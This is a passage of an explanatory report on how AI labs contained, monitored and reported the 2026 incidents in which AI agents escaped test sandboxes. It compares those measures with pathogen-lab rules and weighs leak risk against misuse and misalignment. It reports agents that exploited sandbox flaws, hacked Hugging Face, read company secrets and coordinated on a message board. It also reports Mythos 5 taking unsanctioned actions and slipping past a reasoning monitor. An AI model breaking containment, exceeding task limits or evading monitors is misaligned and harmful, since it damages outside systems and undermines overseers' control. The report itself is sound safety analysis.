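Outsiders can read a company's framework and see when it changes. For example, Anthropic keeps a public record of its old goals, so outsiders can see that it postponed its study of isolated networks. But they cannot check that its clusters block outgoing traffic, or count the people who can copy Claude's weights.

No laboratory has publicly stated its security level, as the speaker acknowledged in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If that guess is right, most would struggle against a determined intelligence agency.

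Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether they worked. The company must get a fuller outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company consults on changes to its safety policy, can also request an outside review of any risk report, though the results may stay private.

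Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first level, at which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

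## How laboratories contain running models and respond to incidents

A laboratory needs separate barriers to stop a running model from attacking other people's systems, because protecting the weights does not prevent this. Each barrier has a rough counterpart in a pathogen laboratory. Most of these barriers were missing or failed in the incidents of 2026.

| Barrier | Counterpart in a pathogen laboratory | OpenAI | Anthropic |
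|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Airlocks, inward airflow, air filters | Failed: agents found unknown software flaws | Failed: the internet connection was open by mistake |
| Checks before a run | Tests of seals and filters | Missed those flaws | Absent |
| Clear limits in the task | Written procedures for each experiment | Weak: general instructions only | Absent |
| Real-time monitoring | Pressure alarms, health checks on staff | Network alarms worked; monitoring of the models' reasoning was absent | Absent |
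| Authority to stop a run | Power to close the laboratory after a spill | Failed in June, worked slowly in July | Worked once somebody looked |
| Reporting | Notice to health authorities | Failed inside the company; public disclosure worked | Worked, but up to eight months after the event |

AISI's case fits the table less well because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its security team noticed the problem about three days after it began.

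### Isolating the test environment

A BSL-3 laboratory is separated from other work areas, and its staff can measure whether air flows inwards. A sandbox is harder to seal because the agents inside it need software and computing power, and every service that provides these is a possible way out, as the shared software service at OpenAI was.

After discovering the attack, OpenAI first cut off all outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes and later removed the software service from them. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. The sandbox and the wider computing cluster each have their own network restrictions, so an agent that gets past one should still face the other. These changes were incomplete in August, and many research jobs stayed on hold until they met the new standard.

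Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It also searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox system to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited several configuration mistakes but had not compromised anything outside. These findings are mildly reassuring, but a clean result from an automated search is not conclusive, since Anthropic's first search for real break-ins missed one.

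### Checking the environment and the task

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July attack, but the tests missed flaws nobody yet knew about. Anthropic could have found its fault much more easily, just by checking whether the environment could reach the internet. The company acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had no process for confirming that a sandbox was sealed.

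Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with new requirements. The requirements apply to organisations that test such models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic also follows them internally.

| Requirement | Related problem in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A sealed sandbox by default, with the settings verified before every test | Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other about internet access |
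| A supervised attempt by the model itself to find weaknesses in the sandbox | OpenAI's agents found flaws that its own tests had missed |
| Confirmation that the task has a solution | Models looked for other routes when a target was unreachable |
| Explicit limits on targets, actions and network use | Anthropic's prompts did not state which systems were in scope |
| Continuous monitoring that alerts a person and ends a run that breaks the limits | Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run without anyone stepping in |

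When a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its limits. AISI's test would have required this decision.

Confirming that a task has a solution conflicts with one purpose of testing. A developer wants some tasks at the edge of what any model can do, and it may not know whether those have solutions. Dropping all 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks would have removed most of what the agents discussed on their message board, as well as the tasks most likely to reveal a new ability. A reliable way for the model to give up seems a better remedy for such tasks, because the developer does not have to know in advance which ones are impossible.

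The supervised escape attempt is also limited because it shows only what a model can find during one exercise, whereas hundreds of copies of OpenAI's agents pooled several days of work. Anthropic therefore wants testers to make long escape attempts before a large test, ideally inside a second sandbox.

### Stating the limits

Pathogen laboratories have written procedures for what staff may do with a sample. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company had told Claude that it had no internet access, but not where it could look for the answer. Anthropic now wants testers to write limits as instructions, such as an order not to use the internet, rather than as descriptions of the environment. An instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, whereas a description becomes false and gives the model reason to treat the internet access as part of the exercise.

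After the incident, OpenAI reran its hacking test with the instructions and software from one of its products, and attacks on outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. This is the best evidence that instructions matter, though the company wrote only that the rate "can drop" that far, not that it always does.

Even a hundredfold drop leaves some risk in a very large test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the same reduction would have left about seven. Seven agents might never have got a message board going, but one capable agent can do damage alone. In Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to stay within the task also became much less effective after only three more turns.

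### Monitoring

The monitoring that worked in 2026 was fairly ordinary. OpenAI's security alarms flagged its agents several times, and AISI's staff noticed unusual data transfers. Most of the evidence for newer monitors and filters comes from applying them to past incidents.

| Safeguard | Result | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network and security alarms | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | In use |
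| OpenAI's current monitoring of model reasoning | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face | Afterwards |
| OpenAI's automatic reviewer | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | Afterwards |
| Anthropic's new real-time blocking monitors | Caught the behaviour reliably | Afterwards |
| Hacking filters from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three of the main incidents | Afterwards |
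| Filters from Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two of the three | Afterwards |
| Anthropic's new monitors that read the reasoning after a run | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others | Afterwards |

Tests on past incidents tend to make a monitor look better than it is. They also provide little information about false alarms, which can make a good monitor useless if staff stop believing its warnings. Anthropic's reviewers had already dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks.

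The monitor's failure to catch Mythos 5 is the most worrying result in the table. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and concluded that nobody was in danger. Mythos 5 got past the monitor in the incident that concerned Anthropic most, apparently without trying to deceive it.

A model's written reasoning may also not accurately explain why it acts, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out, citing research by Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI's monitors also examine what a model does, which helps when its reasoning is misleading.

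OpenAI had monitored many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the test that led to the attack. It has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For Astra, a then-unreleased model that OpenAI thought might be critically dangerous at hacking, it monitors all use that involves tools. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is enough to tempt a company to leave gaps, especially in tests that look routine.

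Anthropic's real-time monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had to modify the version it uses in training, because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor flags its behaviour may learn to evade the monitor instead of changing that behaviour.

### Stopping a run

Alerts help only if staff act on them. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue after an alert, and on 19 July they took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping it.

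OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most severe alerts, whereas previously a run continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

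If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the test would have stopped by 12:33, about two hours before the agents were reading the company's stored secrets. The rule might also have ended the test on 27 June, since that day's alert was genuine. Both conclusions assume that OpenAI would have classed the alerts as severe, and their importance is easier to see in hindsight. The rule also depends on people answering the page, so OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test when nobody responds. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

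A laboratory must also know which models it is running. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the family of models behind the attack had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. The forgotten smallpox vials near Washington resulted from a similar failure to keep track of inventory that lasted for decades.

Both companies also paused some of their other work. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company ran smaller experiments to look for misbehaviour. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It also paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of its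 reinforcement learning, but some environments still awaited manual review.

These pauses were costly, which suggests that the companies took the incidents seriously. Deciding when to restart is just as important. OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests too early in July, and its revised response plan is meant to specify who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

### Reporting and investigation

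Staff have to pass warnings on within a company before anyone can report them outside it. OpenAI did not act on the warning signs that appeared in May, and is now writing rules for which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, and to whom.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack a day after linking the attack to its agents. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic published its first three cases a week after starting its review, and AISI reported its incident a week after noticing it. All three organizations went public reasonably quickly. The long delays at OpenAI and Anthropic came earlier, when nobody had noticed the problem or understood it.

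Outside investigation worked less well. After a serious laboratory accident, an official inquiry can choose which events to examine. But OpenAI itself set the narrow date range for METR and Redwood Research's investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. However, METR still needs the company's consent to investigate.

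### Barriers that fail together

Adding barriers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three barriers each let through one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three.

If a single fault defeats all three barriers one time in 50, the chance of complete failure is at least one in 50, about 20 times as high as before, even though each barrier can still fail only one time in ten. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would barely reduce that chance. Finding and removing the shared fault would reduce it far more.

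Anthropic's incidents had a shared fault of this kind, the mistaken belief that the environment was offline. Because of this belief, the connection was left open, the prompt contained a false statement, and close monitoring probably seemed unnecessary. The model then made a similar mistake in its reasoning, which misled one of the monitors that Anthropic later tested.

The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so the break-in could have weakened that barrier too. There is no evidence that the agents switched the tool off, but OpenAI concluded that it must expect models to attack its security controls. It now wants separate controls for preventing an escape, detecting it and limiting the damage.

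Using AI to guard AI makes it harder to keep the monitor independent of the model it watches. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. That may be the only way to keep up with thousands of fast agents, but a monitor built from a similar model could have the same blind spots as the model it watches. Ordinary network alarms are useful partly because they do not depend on a model's judgement of whether something is real.

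### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Delaney and colleagues explain that the law also requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so companies are mainly required to follow the plans they write.

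As passed, California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to defeat its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law.

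In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The code addresses internal use, but Delaney and colleagues think it is less clear whether the AI Act itself does. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the law does not apply to the summer's tests because it exempts research.

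Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The American government has relied on a voluntary White House accord, which six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed in September 2026. In December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting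 of an independent board committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of AI companies should cover internal use as well as released products. They want auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies, and they call for rules to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also warn that findings can go out of date within days or weeks, so a serious incident should trigger a fresh review. An annual audit could easily have missed OpenAI's message board, which appeared and led to an attack within about two months.

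### How pathogen laboratories are regulated

The strictest rules for pathogen laboratories go further than any of these. To hold select agents, an American laboratory must register with the government, admit only approved people and accept inspections. It must also report a release even if nobody falls ill. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own plan, needs no permission to start training or testing a model, and might not have to report an escape that injures nobody.

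Reporting deadlines for disease can also be shorter. Countries have 24 hours to report a confirmed outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, while SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident. A developer may need longer than a day to work out what an agent did, but it could send a short warning first and the details later. The warning would matter most to victims who have not noticed the break-in, like the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact.

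But much of the world falls well short of the American rules. Garbuglia and colleagues found that 32 of the 34 African countries with a BSL-3 laboratory lacked biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks, covers staff training and incident reporting, but many countries license laboratories without requiring certification to it. There is no binding international oversight. Garbuglia and colleagues recommend an independent international auditing body, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to supervise AI auditors.

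AI should be easier to oversee than BSL-3 laboratories in one respect, because only a small number of companies train the most capable models, whereas there are more than 3,500 BSL-3 sites in 149 countries. The harder problem is finding inspectors who know what to look for. Biologists have had decades to agree on how to test an air filter, but AI companies were still rewriting their containment standards in August 2026, and a new model can make last year's sandbox test obsolete.

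## How much weight leaks deserve beside misuse and misalignment

A developer has limited money and staff for preventing leaks, stopping misuse and keeping its models from misbehaving. The dangers from these three problems overlap, which makes it harder to decide how much each should get.

### Why the shares do not add up

Real incidents can be hard to sort because "leak" describes how a model or its actions got out, while "misuse" and "misalignment" describe what causes the harm. An incident is both a leak and misuse if a gang steals a model and attacks a hospital with it, and both a leak and misalignment if a model breaks out of a test and attacks a company.

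| Incident | Leak | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of Meta's LLaMA weights, 2023 | Yes, a weight leak | Possible for anyone who downloaded them | No |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, a containment failure | No, because nobody told the agents to attack | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking test, 2026 | Doubtful, because AISI had switched internet access on | No | Yes |

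AISI's test is the hardest to classify. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In Anthropic's own test of the same model, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the network connection was open by mistake. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in both tests, but whether that counts as a leak depends on whether the tester meant the connection to be open.

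Even if every catastrophe were sorted correctly, the totals would be misleading because the categories overlap. Suppose ten catastrophes happen, seven through misuse and three through misalignment, and four of the ten began with a leak. The three counts add up to 14 because the four that began with a leak are counted twice.

The attack on Hugging Face required both a sandbox with a way out and a model that would use it. Either a sealed sandbox or a model that kept to its task would have prevented the whole attack, so one could attribute 100% of the harm to the leak and also 100% to misalignment.

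It is more useful to ask how far the total risk would fall if leaks stopped and nothing else changed.

### What leaks add to the total

A simple formula gives the answer:

**added risk = (leaks per year × years at risk × chance of catastrophe per leak) − harm that would have come anyway**

The years at risk are those in which laboratories hold a model that could cause a catastrophe if it leaked. The last term covers catastrophes that whoever obtained the leaked model could have caused anyway, using a released model or one from a rival laboratory.

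The following numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that a dangerous model's weights leak from one of the leading laboratories once every ten years, and that one such leak in 100 leads to a catastrophe. Over five years, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 × 5 × 1%, or 0.5%. Suppose also that in four cases out of five, the attacker would have caused the same catastrophe with a model that anyone could download. Leaks then add only the remaining fifth, which is 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in 1,000.

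Changing one number at a time shows which of them the answer depends on most.

| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | Added risk over that range | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks per year | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.02% to 0.5% | 25 |
| Years at risk | 5 | 2 to 10 | 0.04% to 0.2% | 5 |
| Chance of catastrophe per leak | 1% | 0.01% to 10% | 0.001% to 1% | 1,000 |
| Share that would have happened anyway | 80% | 98% to 20% | 0.01% to 0.4% | 40 |

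The ranges are guesses too, but the chance of catastrophe per leak should have by far the widest, because no leak has gone far enough to show what usually happens next. The estimates for escaped influenza had the same weakness, since most of their uncertainty came from what would follow an infection. Even a perfect record of every leak would therefore leave most of the uncertainty. The leak rate still matters because it is the input a laboratory can do most about.

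The risks from weight leaks and containment failures should be estimated separately. Suppose that containment failures happen ten times a year, that one in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe, and that half of those catastrophes would have happened anyway once the model reached customers. Over five years, containment failures would add 0.025 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, a quarter as much as weight leaks, although they are 100 times as frequent. Combining the two and giving every leak a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would predict about one catastrophe every ten years.

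The inputs also tend to change together. A more capable model is more tempting to steal, more useful in an attack and harder to match with a model anyone can download. If the leak rate and the chance that a leak leads to catastrophe both doubled, and the share of those catastrophes that would have happened without the leak fell from 80% to 60%, the added risk would be eight times as high. An estimate based on last year's models could therefore be badly out of date even if it was accurate at the time.

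### What 272 experts expected

Expert surveys are one way to estimate quantities that nobody can measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to judge 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

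For each risk, the experts estimated the probabilities, adding up to 100%, of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

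| Risk | Experts in the subject | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misaligned goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| AI system security | 103 | More than 5% | 5% to 10% |

With pragmatic measures, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and AI system security was not among the five risks that stayed above 10%. This implies a range of 5% to 10% for AI system security.

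The category in the last row is both too broad and too narrow to show how the experts view leaks. It covers any weakness that lets people break into an AI system, take data from it or manipulate what it does, so it includes tricking a shop's chatbot into offering a discount. Saeri and colleagues published five expert comments on the category, and none mentions stolen weights. One is about plug-ins and software supply chains, and another is about malicious prompts.

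The definitions of dangerous capabilities and misaligned goals both mention self-proliferation, in which a model spreads copies of itself. If a thief used a stolen model to build a weapon, the harm would come under weapons and cyberattacks. The risk from leaks is therefore spread across at least four categories, and the study gives no separate figure for it.

Adding and subtracting the study's percentages can't produce a separate figure for leaks either, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. MIT Sloan's announcement of the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the percentages into a single figure for this reason.

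### How far to trust the percentages

The percentages in the table cover financial catastrophes as well as mass deaths, so a wave of cybercrime that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already did more damage than that every year. The chance of a million deaths must therefore be lower than the figures in the table, perhaps much lower. The percentages are easy to misread as forecasts of mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions.

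Earlier forecasting projects gave far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They used stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, so the comparison is rough. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record of accuracy did.

The choice of experts probably also raised the figures. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey on AI risk, and respondents rated only subjects in which they claimed expertise. For example, only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, and they gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe with pragmatic measures in place, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. It is hard to see how AI data centres could do that much damage by 2030, unless these respondents were counting financial losses or something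 else short of a million deaths.

Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, presented the results in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of each risk and not only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would barely change, AI might not have increased the risks, and might only be associated with them because people now use it for almost everything. The last term of the formula raises the same problem. An expert who expects a huge cyberattack by 2030 may be right, but the attack counts as a harm from AI only if it would not have happened without AI, and as a harm from a leak only if it would not have happened without the leak.

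The survey also ended before the incidents of 2026. Experts who had read about the attack on Hugging Face might have rated misaligned goals or AI system security differently.

### Closed weights and biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closer to measuring how much harm a weight leak could do. In a survey published in 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with excellent forecasting records, to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

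| Situation | Median expert's estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with precautions in place | 0.4% |

The precautions would require developers to keep the weights of leading models closed and to protect those models against jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order would also have to check their customers and refuse suspicious orders. Together, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI had added, or about nine-tenths.

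The experts evidently thought precautions could work, but the result does not show how much of the benefit comes from closed weights, because the institute had bundled them with protection against jailbreaking. A leak of the weights would defeat both protections, but the checks on DNA orders would continue, so it would probably undo only part of the improvement.

The forecasters also underestimated how fast AI was improving. Most did not expect a model to match top virologists on a test of written problems about failed experiments until after 2030, but the institute and the company SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a risk of 1.5% a year. However, people who misjudged how hard the test was for AI may also have misjudged what passing it would mean, since solving written problems is not the same as making a virus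 in a laboratory. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, describes the abilities as hypothetical, and nobody has shown that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza.

### A low risk that depends on limited ability

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, checked that conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well.

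They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it required no cuts, and METR says the company did not change any conclusions. The criticisms are more convincing because Anthropic could have blocked them, but METR could not check whether the internal report was accurate.

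If the risk is low because current models have limited ability, it could rise with the next model even if the company's precautions stay just as good. In the formula, the chance of catastrophe per leak would rise while the leak rate stayed the same. A year of harmless containment failures would then be poor evidence about the following year.

METR's companion review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on much more information, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This matters for theft because the case for the most expensive security depends on whether a thief could use the stolen models to build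 better ones.

### The case that theft undoes every other safeguard

A stolen model comes without most of its safeguards, so a single theft can make years of work on them useless against anyone who gets a copy. Sella Nevo, who argues for a government-owned SL5 data centre, is the clearest advocate of making it a high priority to prevent such theft. The SL5 Task Force takes a similar view. Saeri and colleagues add that one model can enable many kinds of harm, so securing its weights can in principle reduce several risks at once.

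The argument for giving weight to leaks gets stronger as the other safeguards improve. Suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm without safeguards, safeguards prevent 90 of them, and there is a one-in-five chance of a theft that restores the full 100. The expected harm is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100, or 28 units, which is 18 more than if theft were impossible. Improving the safeguards until they prevent 99 units would reduce the expected harm to 20.8, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it to 19.

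This calculation's weak point is its assumption that a theft restores all the harm. That could be true if the thief posts the model online, but an intelligence agency would probably keep it secret, and has little reason to help strangers make biological weapons. If the total after such a theft were 20 units instead of 100, the expected harm would be 12 units, with theft accounting for only two of them. The priority theft deserves therefore depends on who is expected to steal the model, and the attackers most able to steal a leading model are also among the least likely to share it. They might still use it to do other kinds of damage, including to the country they stole it from.

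Theft also does not undo every other safeguard. Software fixes and checks on DNA orders still work against a stolen model. And safeguards often fail without theft. For example, the contractors who used Anthropic's models without the biology filters needed only an access key.

The panel that Gekker and colleagues consulted also ranked theft highly. But it was choosing among improvements in AI security, so its ranking cannot show whether security deserves more money than alignment research.

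### The case that open-weight models will soon catch up

The opposite view is that a leak only makes capabilities public slightly sooner, because open-weight models are just a few months behind the best closed ones. The blogger who objected to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 made this argument.

Others accept parts of the argument but don't draw the same conclusion. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that open-weight models are rapidly catching up with closed ones and that nobody can contain them after release, but it uses this to argue for a middle course between the two. Rescorla (2026) says in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that models are already capable enough to help attackers. If so, many attackers don't need to wait for a leak.

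In the biosecurity survey, the median expert thought that AI able to help half of non-experts make influenza would add 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. As a rough estimate, leaking such a model online six months before an open-weight model caught up would add about 0.5 points over those six months. The open-weight release would then add 0.95 points every year until somebody introduced better precautions.

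On these figures, the release does more damage than the leak within about six months, which supports the view that leaks are the smaller problem. But half a percentage point is a lot of risk from one mistake, since a one-in-200 chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people amounts to at least 500 expected deaths. The comparison also gives a reason to worry about publishing such a model, but that danger is not a good reason to ignore leaks.

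The argument also assumes that open-weight developers will keep publishing and keep up. They might stop publishing if their models became dangerous enough, or their governments might stop them. They may also be keeping up partly because of leaks. If the American agencies are right about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, some of the harm that "would have come anyway" would come through partial leaks, and better protection would put those developers further behind.

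Finally, open-weight models are irrelevant to most containment failures. An open-weight model as capable as OpenAI's, released a few months later, would not have helped Hugging Face.

### The case that leaks are a symptom of misalignment

A well-behaved model would not need a perfect sandbox, because it would notice an open connection and either leave it alone or report it. On this view, laboratories should focus on the model's behaviour, because agents can find new holes faster than staff can close the old ones, as happened at OpenAI in July.

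METR comes closest to this position, though more in how it classifies risks than in anything it recommends. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate outside their developer's control. METR presents this as a misalignment risk. Anthropic's August report similarly lists sandboxing and weight security under misalignment, as ways to block a model that tries to cause harm.

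AISI's test offers some support. Its agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. If the 43 runs that Anthropic describes were all the runs with Mythos 5, then that model took such actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), and other models did so in one of 79 (about 1%) under similar conditions. The choice of model evidently made a large difference.

But turning off internet access would have prevented all ten, whichever model was running. AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in its hacking tests, which took much less time than retraining a model. Anyone can check whether a connection is closed, and checking whether a model is aligned is currently harder, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's report makes clear. Until that changes, a laboratory needs containment partly in case it is wrong about its models.

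Poor containment may also make alignment worse. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face had access to the message board during part of its training. If agents that used the board earned higher rewards, training would have reinforced that behavior, and leaks would be a partial cause of misalignment.

Better alignment would not remove the risk from theft, because a thief can steal a perfectly aligned model and retrain it to do as it is told. At most, it would prevent containment failures and stop a model from helping someone steal its own weights.

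### The size of a risk and the cost of reducing it

Spending on a smaller risk can reduce the total risk more than spending the same amount on a larger one. Suppose that misalignment has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and that leaks add 0.1%. A research programme that reduces the risk from misalignment by one-hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. A security programme that costs the same and halves the risk from leaks lowers it by 0.05 points.

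That advantage would not last, because halving the remaining leaks would save 0.025 points and halving them again would save only 0.0125, less than the research programme would. On these invented numbers, it would make sense to buy the first two rounds of security and then switch to research.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts how easy each risk would be to reduce, or which measures would work. Comparing the two scenarios may not answer these questions either. Pragmatic measures took ten points off dangerous capabilities, nine off weapons and cyberattacks and eight off misaligned goals, but all three fell by a similar proportion, slightly less than half. The experts may simply have felt that reasonable efforts would roughly halve any large risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that the bigger falls may only reflect higher starting points.

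Some measures for preventing leaks take far more time and money than others. Checking before a test whether the sandbox can reach the internet takes very little time, and providing a working command for giving up takes little effort. Constant monitoring costs much more, and an SL5 data centre would cost more again. Giving all leak prevention a single priority would either delay the easy measures until the expensive ones had been debated, or lead to the expensive ones being approved because the easy ones were worthwhile.

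Some measures also work against more than one problem. A monitor that reads what agents do could catch a misaligned model, an employee misusing one, or an attempt to copy the weights. A company that counted the whole cost as spending on leak prevention might conclude that monitoring was too expensive, even if it would have paid that much for all three benefits. Refusal training, by contrast, does a good deal against misuse by ordinary customers but almost nothing against someone who steals the weights.

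How leaks rank against misuse and misalignment matters most for expensive choices, such as whether to pay for SL5 or delay a model until its security is better. Those choices depend on the chance that a leak leads to catastrophe, which people know less about than any other number involved. A laboratory can decide on simple measures, such as checking its network settings, without knowing that chance.
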